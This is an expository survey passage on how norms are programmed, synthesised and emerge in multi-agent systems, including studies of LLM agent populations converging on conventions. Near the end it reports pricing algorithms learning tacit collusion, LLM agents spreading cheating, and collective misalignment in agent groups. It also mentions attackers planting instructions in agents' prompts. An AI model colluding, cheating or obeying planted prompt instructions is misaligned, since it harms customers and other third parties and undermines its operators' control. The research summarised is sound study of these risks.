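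The norms prevented collisions as well as traffic lights did and caused shorter delays. A trip that would take 19 steps on an empty road took 27 under IRON's norms and 46 with the lights. But the lights let only one of the four lanes go at a time, so better-designed lights might have narrowed the gap.

IRON also succeeded in every run when cars violated norms up to half the time. Its success rate fell at higher violation rates, and above 80% it found no stable norms. Even at the lower rates, 100 runs produced about 20 different sets of norms. Designers who run IRON twice on the same junction may therefore get two different working norm programs.

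*On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes later versions with further aims. One of them, LION, is designed to leave agents as much freedom as possible. Having fewer norms does not guarantee this, because the single norm "always give way" restricts a driver more than several specific norms would.

The simulated cars violated norms at random, so the experiments do not show whether a car that weighed its own interests would obey. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) address this with an evolutionary algorithm that produces norms agents have good reason to follow. They also tested it in simulated traffic.

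### Norms with a memory

IRON's norms apply in the same way whenever a situation recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues show in *Normative Multiagent Systems* that such norms can't achieve some goals. Suppose a producer can serve one customer at a time and two are waiting. If a norm forbids serving one of them in this situation, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids nothing, the producer may serve the same customer every time. To guarantee that both get served, the norm has to make them take turns, which requires a record of whose turn it is.

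*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding such norms. It represents a norm as a Mealy machine, a device with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the state of the environment, outputs a list of forbidden actions for each agent, and updates its internal state. The designer supplies the agents' possible actions, the effects of those actions, any existing norms and a goal, but does not need to know what the agents want.

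The algorithm adds an imaginary player to the system. This player can only forbid actions to the others. The algorithm then searches for a strategy that lets this player guarantee the goal, and converts the strategy into a norm.

In one example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. Asking leads to a moment of work, and if both agents wait, there is a moment of rest. The goal is that agent 1 can have two moments of rest in a row after any work. A norm that forbids agent 2 from asking during the two steps after each request achieves this. But a norm that forbids agent 2 from ever asking also meets the goal, because then no work occurs. If agent 2 should still be able to ask, the designer has to include that in the goal.

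Goals from earlier rounds of synthesis can get lost in the same way. Alechina and colleagues mention that a uniform speed limit of 20 mph would also slow ambulances, and suggest adding the old goals to the new one.

The method is very general but can be very slow. If the goal is to ensure that certain agents can do something, such as ambulances parking in their own bays, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. It grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion when n is 5. If the goal is to prevent a group from doing something, such as organising a road race, the general bound has another level of exponent. Huang and colleagues use a less expressive language for goals, and their version of the problem takes ordinary exponential time.

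### Learning a norm from labelled behaviour

Some goals concern things a norm cannot regulate. A traffic authority wants to avoid collisions, but drivers do not directly control whether they collide. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from recordings of behaviour, each labelled good or bad. If the recorded collisions always happen at very high speeds, an algorithm can propose a speed limit without a model of the cars.

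In this problem, each norm has a condition, a forbidden or required state, and a deadline. The algorithm has to find a norm that agents violate in every bad recording and in no good one. Finding even one such norm is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations. One reason is that each choice affects many recordings. If a speed limit ends earlier, drivers who sped up harmlessly further along the road no longer violate it, but drivers whose speeding there caused a collision may no longer violate it either. The condition and the forbidden state involve similar trade-offs, and the algorithm has to get all three parts right together.

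Sometimes no norm of this kind exists. Suppose a good recording goes through states s1, s2 and s3, and a bad one differs only in staying in s1 one step longer. A conditional norm cannot count steps, so it cannot separate the two, though a norm with a memory could.

### Revising a norm that a person wrote

In practice, a system usually has norms already. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change that makes an existing prohibition fit the recordings is also NP-complete. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore use an approximate method called DDNR. One of their examples is a norm that forbids cars to exceed 70 km/h between the 2nd and 7th kilometres of a motorway. DDNR can revise such a norm in three ways:

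- **Weakening** makes it prohibit less, for example by ending the limit sooner.
- **Strengthening** makes it prohibit more, for example by including trucks.
- **Alteration** changes what it prohibits, and can relax one part while tightening another.

DDNR generates candidate norms and picks the one with the highest accuracy, which is the share of recorded journeys that the norm classifies correctly. In the experiment, a journey was good if the vehicle kept its emissions below a threshold and covered the 10 kilometres in under 450 seconds. The norms could refer only to properties such as speed, distance and vehicle type.

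The researchers ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles, each with a different randomly generated norm. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norms. The original norms had an average accuracy of 54%, which rose to 56% with weakening, 75% with strengthening and 78% with alteration, but at least half of the norms did not improve with strengthening. In the full study, accuracy improved by about 30% on the recordings DDNR had used, but only about 13% on new ones.

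Because the original norms were random, these figures do not show how much DDNR would improve a norm that an engineer had chosen carefully. Accuracy also measures only how well a norm classifies past journeys. Drivers may change their behaviour once the authority enforces a new norm, in ways that the old recordings cannot show.

### Changing the norm or the fine

A norm can fail in two ways. Agents may obey it without achieving the system's goal, in which case the norm needs to change. Or they may ignore it, in which case a larger sanction may be enough.

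Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz developed a framework in 2019 and 2020 that makes both kinds of change while the system runs. As described in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023), the framework uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to link obeying or violating norms with the system's objectives. The 2019 version selects a suitable set of norms from a collection, or assembles a new set if none of them works. The 2020 version revises the sanctions. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz planned to combine the framework, which suggests whether to weaken, strengthen or alter a norm, with DDNR, which can work out the new wording.

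### Learning from use cases

Designers can also correct a norm program by giving examples of what it should do. Corapi and colleagues did this in 2011 with inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for rules or rule changes that produce the right result for every example. They applied it to the answer set programs behind InstAL, the language for modelling institutions.

The examples are use cases, which a developer writes as sequences of events with the desired outcomes. For the tendering process, a use case might describe a bid that arrives after the deadline and specify that it must not count. If the program registers the bid anyway, the learning system searches for an incorrect or missing rule. The developer still has to think of the late bid, because the system looks for errors only in cases that the examples cover.

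### Synthesis at an agent's request

In the system built by Morris-Martin and colleagues, the examples come from the agents. An agent that runs into a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected instead. The request then goes through four steps:

1. A special agent called a synthesiser collects up to seven recorded states from around the time of the problem.
2. A learning program, XHAIL, uses these as examples and proposes a change to the InstAL rules.
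3. The other synthesisers vote on whether the agents they look after could still carry out the action.
4. If a majority agrees, an agent called the Oracle makes the final decision. It rejects any change on a list of unacceptable revisions.

The researchers tested the system on a building where agents visit rooms. In one experiment, the rules treated any overcrowded room as a violation, and the system had to learn an exception for meetings. Here is the rule before and after, in simplified form:

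```
before:  capacityExceededViol(L) when
            occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y)

after:   capacityExceededViol(L) when
            occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y), not meeting(L)
```

L is the room, X is the number of agents in it, and Y is its capacity. The result is an ordinary InstAL program, so a person can read it and check it in the same ways as a hand-written one.

Each experiment had eight runs:

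| Task | Runs with a successful revision |
|---|---|
| Delete a rule that penalises the first agent to enter a room | 6 |
| Add a missing rule that records which room an agent is in | 5 |
| Add the exception for meetings | 8 |
| Delete one rule and remove an impossible condition from another | 8 |

The failures occurred because a synthesiser monitored only the agents assigned to it and sometimes lacked the examples it needed. In three runs of the second experiment, the researchers had to stop the learning program by hand.

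The experiments show that the method can repair a norm program while the system is running, but the researchers had planted each fault and knew the right repair. They also marked by hand which rules the method could change, since the search would otherwise have been too large.

In the experiment with meetings, XHAIL sometimes proposed deleting the capacity rule. This would have solved the problem for every agent that complained, since none could then violate the rule. The Oracle rejected the proposal because its list ruled out the deletion. The agents' requests contained no reason to limit the number of agents in a room, so the system's designers had to supply that part of the goal.

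## Norm emergence, and the three approaches compared

Norm synthesis still needs a designer to supply a goal, but norm emergence does not, because the agents learn from their own payoffs. The usual example is a road without rules, where drivers can use either side as long as they all use the same one.

### How a small majority grows

Lopez (2015), in *Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas*, gives these payoffs for two drivers who meet on such a road:

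| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 each | -1 each |
| **Driver keeps right** | -1 each | 1 each |

This is a coordination game with two equally good solutions. Drivers cannot work out from the payoffs which one the others will choose, so they have to learn from experience.

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies a simple learning rule called highest cumulative reward. Agents meet in random pairs and play the game. Each agent adds up what each action has earned over a recent period, and switches if the other action has the higher total. Suppose a driver has kept left five times and met two drivers who kept left and three who kept right. Keeping left has earned -1 in total. Keeping right, which the driver has never tried, has earned 0, so the driver switches.

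The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs, but in this game it amounts to copying the majority of the drivers it has met. Write n(a,b) for the number of times the agent played a and its partner played b:

```
payoff from b          >  payoff from a
n(b,b) - n(b,a)        >  n(a,a) - n(a,b)
n(b,b) + n(a,b)        >  n(a,a) + n(b,a)
partners who played b  >  partners who played a
```

A small majority can grow when drivers adopt the side they see most often. Suppose 55 of 100 drivers keep left. In a single meeting, a driver has about a 55% chance of seeing someone keep left, but over nine meetings, the chance of seeing left more often than right is about 62%. If all the drivers then adopted the side they had seen more often, about 62 would keep left. After a second round of nine meetings each, about 77 would, and after a third, about 97.

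In a real simulation the agents update at different times, and the majority can switch from one group to the other while the two are nearly equal. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the majority then grows quickly at first and more slowly towards the end, because the last few dissenters have to wait until the random draw picks them. They proved that the population will almost certainly agree if the process runs long enough, and will then never leave the convention. They also proved that, with n agents, no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee agreement in fewer than on the order of n log n meetings.

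In their simulations, 100 agents started with random choices and had 800 meetings, or 16 per agent on average. In 3,010 of 4,000 trials, more than 85% of the agents ended up with the same action. That number rose to 3,298 when agents erased their memories each time they switched actions. Old observations can mislead an agent because the population has since changed.

### When has a norm emerged?

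Shoham and Tennenholtz required 85% agreement in some experiments and 95% in others. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, most researchers use 90%, but thresholds in the literature range from 35% to 100%.

The choice of threshold makes a practical difference. If 85 of 100 drivers keep left, two drivers who meet at random will be on conflicting sides about 26% of the time. If 95 keep left, the figure is about 10%. A researcher could report that a norm had emerged in both cases, even though the first road would be too dangerous to use. At a threshold of 35%, a "norm" may be no more than the most popular of several habits. Full agreement may never come, because small isolated groups can keep their own conventions.

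A percentage measured at one moment also does not show that the pattern will last. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite simulations with lying agents in which one norm replaced another in an endless cycle.

Even a lasting regularity may not be a norm. All the animals in a dry landscape may drink at the same waterhole simply because of the landscape. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a norm. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. The uniformity must depend, or have once depended, on agents' ability to reward or punish one another. And the group must be able to settle on different behaviours when the experiment is repeated. High-speed trading fails the last test. Firms invest in speed because their rivals do, but every market of this kind ends up with firms competing on speed.

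### Naming conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents form conventions too in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Each group had 24 copies of one model. Two agents at a time each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt told each agent to maximise its points and listed its last five meetings, but did not mention a group.

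All four models formed group-wide conventions, three of them within 15 rounds, where a round has as many meetings as there are agents. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of up to 200 and in groups with 26 letters to choose from. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested newer models, and those that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the simple programs in the classic version of this game, which need a median of 2,076 meetings.

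Although the letters were interchangeable, some won more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. The table also shows how many "committed" agents, which always use the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | First choice is M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
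|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

No model had a statistically significant preference on its first move, but groups of Llama agents nearly always settled on M. Claude's result, a split of 26 to 14, is less clear, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

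The bias comes from how agents react to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M against a partner who played Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. Without a bias, an agent with the opposite history would have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45% of the time. Agents that start neutral therefore lean towards M by their third meeting, and each agent that leans makes M more successful for the others. Testing a single agent without a history would not have revealed the bias.

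The committed minorities ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, so the largest was actually a majority. Experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began with a consensus on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. These figures are rough because they come from only three to ten runs per case.

Anagnou and Salge accept the naming convention as a norm by their tests, though only weakly because of the bias. They also point out that the experimenters put the points in the prompt, and that rewards for matching are known to produce conventions. The study therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when matching is rewarded, but not which conventions they would form in a job without such rewards.

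### Regularities and rules

No agent in the naming game stores a rule such as "use M". An agent that picks Q loses 50 points for failing to match its partner, not for breaking a rule. Morris-Martin and colleagues call such a norm implicit, meaning that it is a regularity an observer sees in the agents' behaviour. An explicit norm, such as one written in NPL or InstAL, is a deontic statement that a program can read.

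The difference matters to a norm interpreter. It can calculate that 95% of drivers keep left, but it can't report a driver who keeps right as a violator until somebody writes a norm against keeping right. Haynes and colleagues similarly distinguish a convention, which describes what agents do, from a norm, which prescribes what they ought to do and exposes violators to punishment. A convention can become a norm once agents start to punish those who depart from it.

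Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds separately, and Morris-Martin and colleagues argue for joining them. One reason they give is that when agents merely choose the action with the highest reward, it is doubtful whether they are following a norm at all. If a social norm were written down, agents could weigh it as they weigh a law, and researchers could tell whether the agents had adopted it.

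Another reason is that the two kinds can support each other. Laws suit behaviour that a society cannot leave to chance, but they work better when they match custom. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a study of extortion by organised crime, which found that legal measures succeeded immediately only in Georgia, where social norms supported them.

New laws could also come from emergent norms. Papers on explicit norms seldom explain where a new norm comes from. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a system could detect a useful regularity and turn it into an obligation, much as disapproval of smoking in public places led to laws against it. They found only one line of research that had tried something similar, a set of simulations by Ghorbani and others in which the strategy that most agents proposed became the rule for everyone.

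The conversion still requires someone to decide parts of the norm, because records of drivers who keep left do not show whether overtaking on the right is a violation, or what the fine should be. Popularity is also a poor test of whether a habit is good, and a bad habit becomes harder to change once it is law.

### Steering what emerges

Haynes and colleagues divide steering into three steps: detect an emerging pattern, evaluate whether it benefits the agents and the system, and then encourage or discourage it. The evaluation prevents a pattern from being encouraged just because it is common, but somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit.

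One way to encourage a norm is to add agents that never change their behaviour. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe simulations with "norm entrepreneurs", which suggest a rule to other agents. When they reached about 30% of the population, their rule prevailed even if a different rule was already established, but they did not speed up the process.

How fast a new norm emerges also depends on which agents have fixed preferences. Lopez simulated a network of 100 drivers who all kept to the same side, and then fixed the preferences of ten of them to start a change. A new norm emerged fastest when those ten were the best connected. It took much longer with ten drivers of middling importance, and longer still with the ten least connected.

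An operator cannot assume that such numbers hold in another system. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites evidence that the critical mass depends on how agents meet in groups, and reports that the shape of the network and the way agents move have similar effects. Competitors can use these methods too, and may be able to change a marketplace's conventions if they can place a few stubborn agents in it. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could do the same by planting instructions in agents' prompts.

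### Three ways to run a junction

A junction is harder than a road because the two cars have to do different things, with one going while the other waits. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) models situations like this as an anti-coordination game, which has two possible norms, one for each way of assigning the actions. Copying the majority's action would cause collisions here, because if most cars drove on, they all would.

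Cars can solve this if they can tell their positions apart. Each car then chooses between two conventions, "the car on the left goes first" and "the car on the right goes first". If both cars use the same convention, one goes and one waits, but if they use different ones, they either crash or both wait. This choice has the same structure as the game on the open road, so the same learning rule can work.

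With norm programming, the author picks one of the two conventions and attaches a fine, and the norm applies from the first car onwards. But if the norm is "give way to any car on your left" and four cars arrive at once, one from each direction, each has a car on its left, so none may go. This deadlock stays in the program until a person or a checking tool finds it.

The norm synthesis method IRON had to observe collisions before it could derive its norms. Other synthesis methods start from the cars' positions. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), a norm lists what the car in each role must not do.

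With norm emergence, nobody needs to detect collisions or write rules, but the cars have to learn from failure. If they start with random conventions, half of their meetings end in a crash or a standoff, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real street. Cars from another town may also arrive with the opposite convention. Where many conflicts depend on one another, as in a network of junctions, emergence may not produce suitable norms, according to work by Morales and others that Morris-Martin and colleagues cite.

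| | Norm programming | Norm synthesis | Norm emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the norm? | Its author | An algorithm, guided by the designer's goal | Nobody in particular |
| What must be known beforehand? | The situations to regulate and the right rule for each | A goal, plus a model of the system, recorded behaviour or a test for conflicts | Little about the norm, but agents must meet often and learn from the results |
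| Is it written down? | Yes | Usually | No, unless somebody records it later |
| How does it change? | Someone edits the program | The algorithm runs again or revises the norm | Agents change their behaviour, sometimes because of a committed minority |
| Who answers for it? | The author and the operator who put it into force | The designer who set the goal and the operator who accepted the result | Hard to say, since each owner controls only their own agent |
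| How does it typically fail? | It omits a case or demands the impossible | It meets the stated goal in an unwanted way | It settles on a harmful convention, or on several incompatible ones |

The answers about responsibility are the least settled. An operator who sees a harmful convention emerge and does nothing could reasonably share the blame, but the operator did not choose the convention.

### Can programmed norms adapt?

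A common and partly correct criticism of programmed norms is that they cannot adapt. A fixed set of norms tends to lose relevance when circumstances change, as Morris-Martin and colleagues observe, and a norm program does not detect this by itself.

But a norm program can change. Several of the synthesis methods revise written norms while the system runs, and 2OPL lets a program alter its own norms. Morris-Martin and colleagues also describe a system by Campos and others, in which assistant agents propose new regulations and adopt those that win a majority vote. The system measures how well the regulations worked and updates or removes those that worked poorly. It also tightens the rules when many agents disobey.

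Emergent norms can be very hard to change. In the model of Shoham and Tennenholtz, agents never leave a convention once they all share it, and most of the language-model groups kept theirs until committed agents intervened. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart counted slowness to change among the defects of a society that has only unwritten norms, along with uncertainty and inefficient enforcement, as Haynes and colleagues summarise it. Even a law may not change such norms quickly. Laws against duelling, for example, long failed to stop army officers who felt obliged to defend their honour. Hart's remedy for the slowness was a rule that specifies how other rules may be changed. Unlike a habit, a written norm program can contain such a rule.

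Programmed norms lack a signal that they need to change. Revising them works only if a person or an algorithm measures the results and has a standard for what counts as a good one.

### Do emergent norms suit their population?

The opposite claim is that emergent norms suit the agents who live by them, because those agents produced them. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, note that such norms are typically more self-enforcing than laws imposed from above. For example, once everyone keeps left, a driver who switches to the right loses points.

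A self-enforcing norm can still be a bad one. The convergence proof by Shoham and Tennenholtz covers only games in which two good conventions have the same payoff. Suppose keeping left had a payoff of 1 and keeping right had a payoff of 2. If all the drivers started on the left, none would ever switch under the same learning rule, because their total for the left would always be positive and their total for the untried right would remain 0. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* likewise finds that conventions for resolving conflicts emerge from learning, but that their stability and efficiency depend on the agents' payoffs.

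Groups can also settle on something that their members did not prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the naming game with eleven pairs of socially sensitive words. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed individual preferences, and sometimes created a preference among neutral agents. Given "straight" and "gay", for example, a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Flint and colleagues simulated the groups using probabilities extracted from each model, and the results closely matched runs with the models themselves.

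Larger groups may therefore be more predictable without being more representative. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500 and concluded that groups of more than 50 are likely at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

Some emergent norms are harmful. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Horiguchi and others in which language-model agents could cheat and punish one another. When prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents who punished cheaters were themselves punished.

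A norm can also benefit the agents that follow it while harming others. In simulations by Calvano and others, which Anagnou and Salge also discuss, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. Nobody had programmed them to collude. The customers who paid the higher prices had no part in the interactions that produced the norm.
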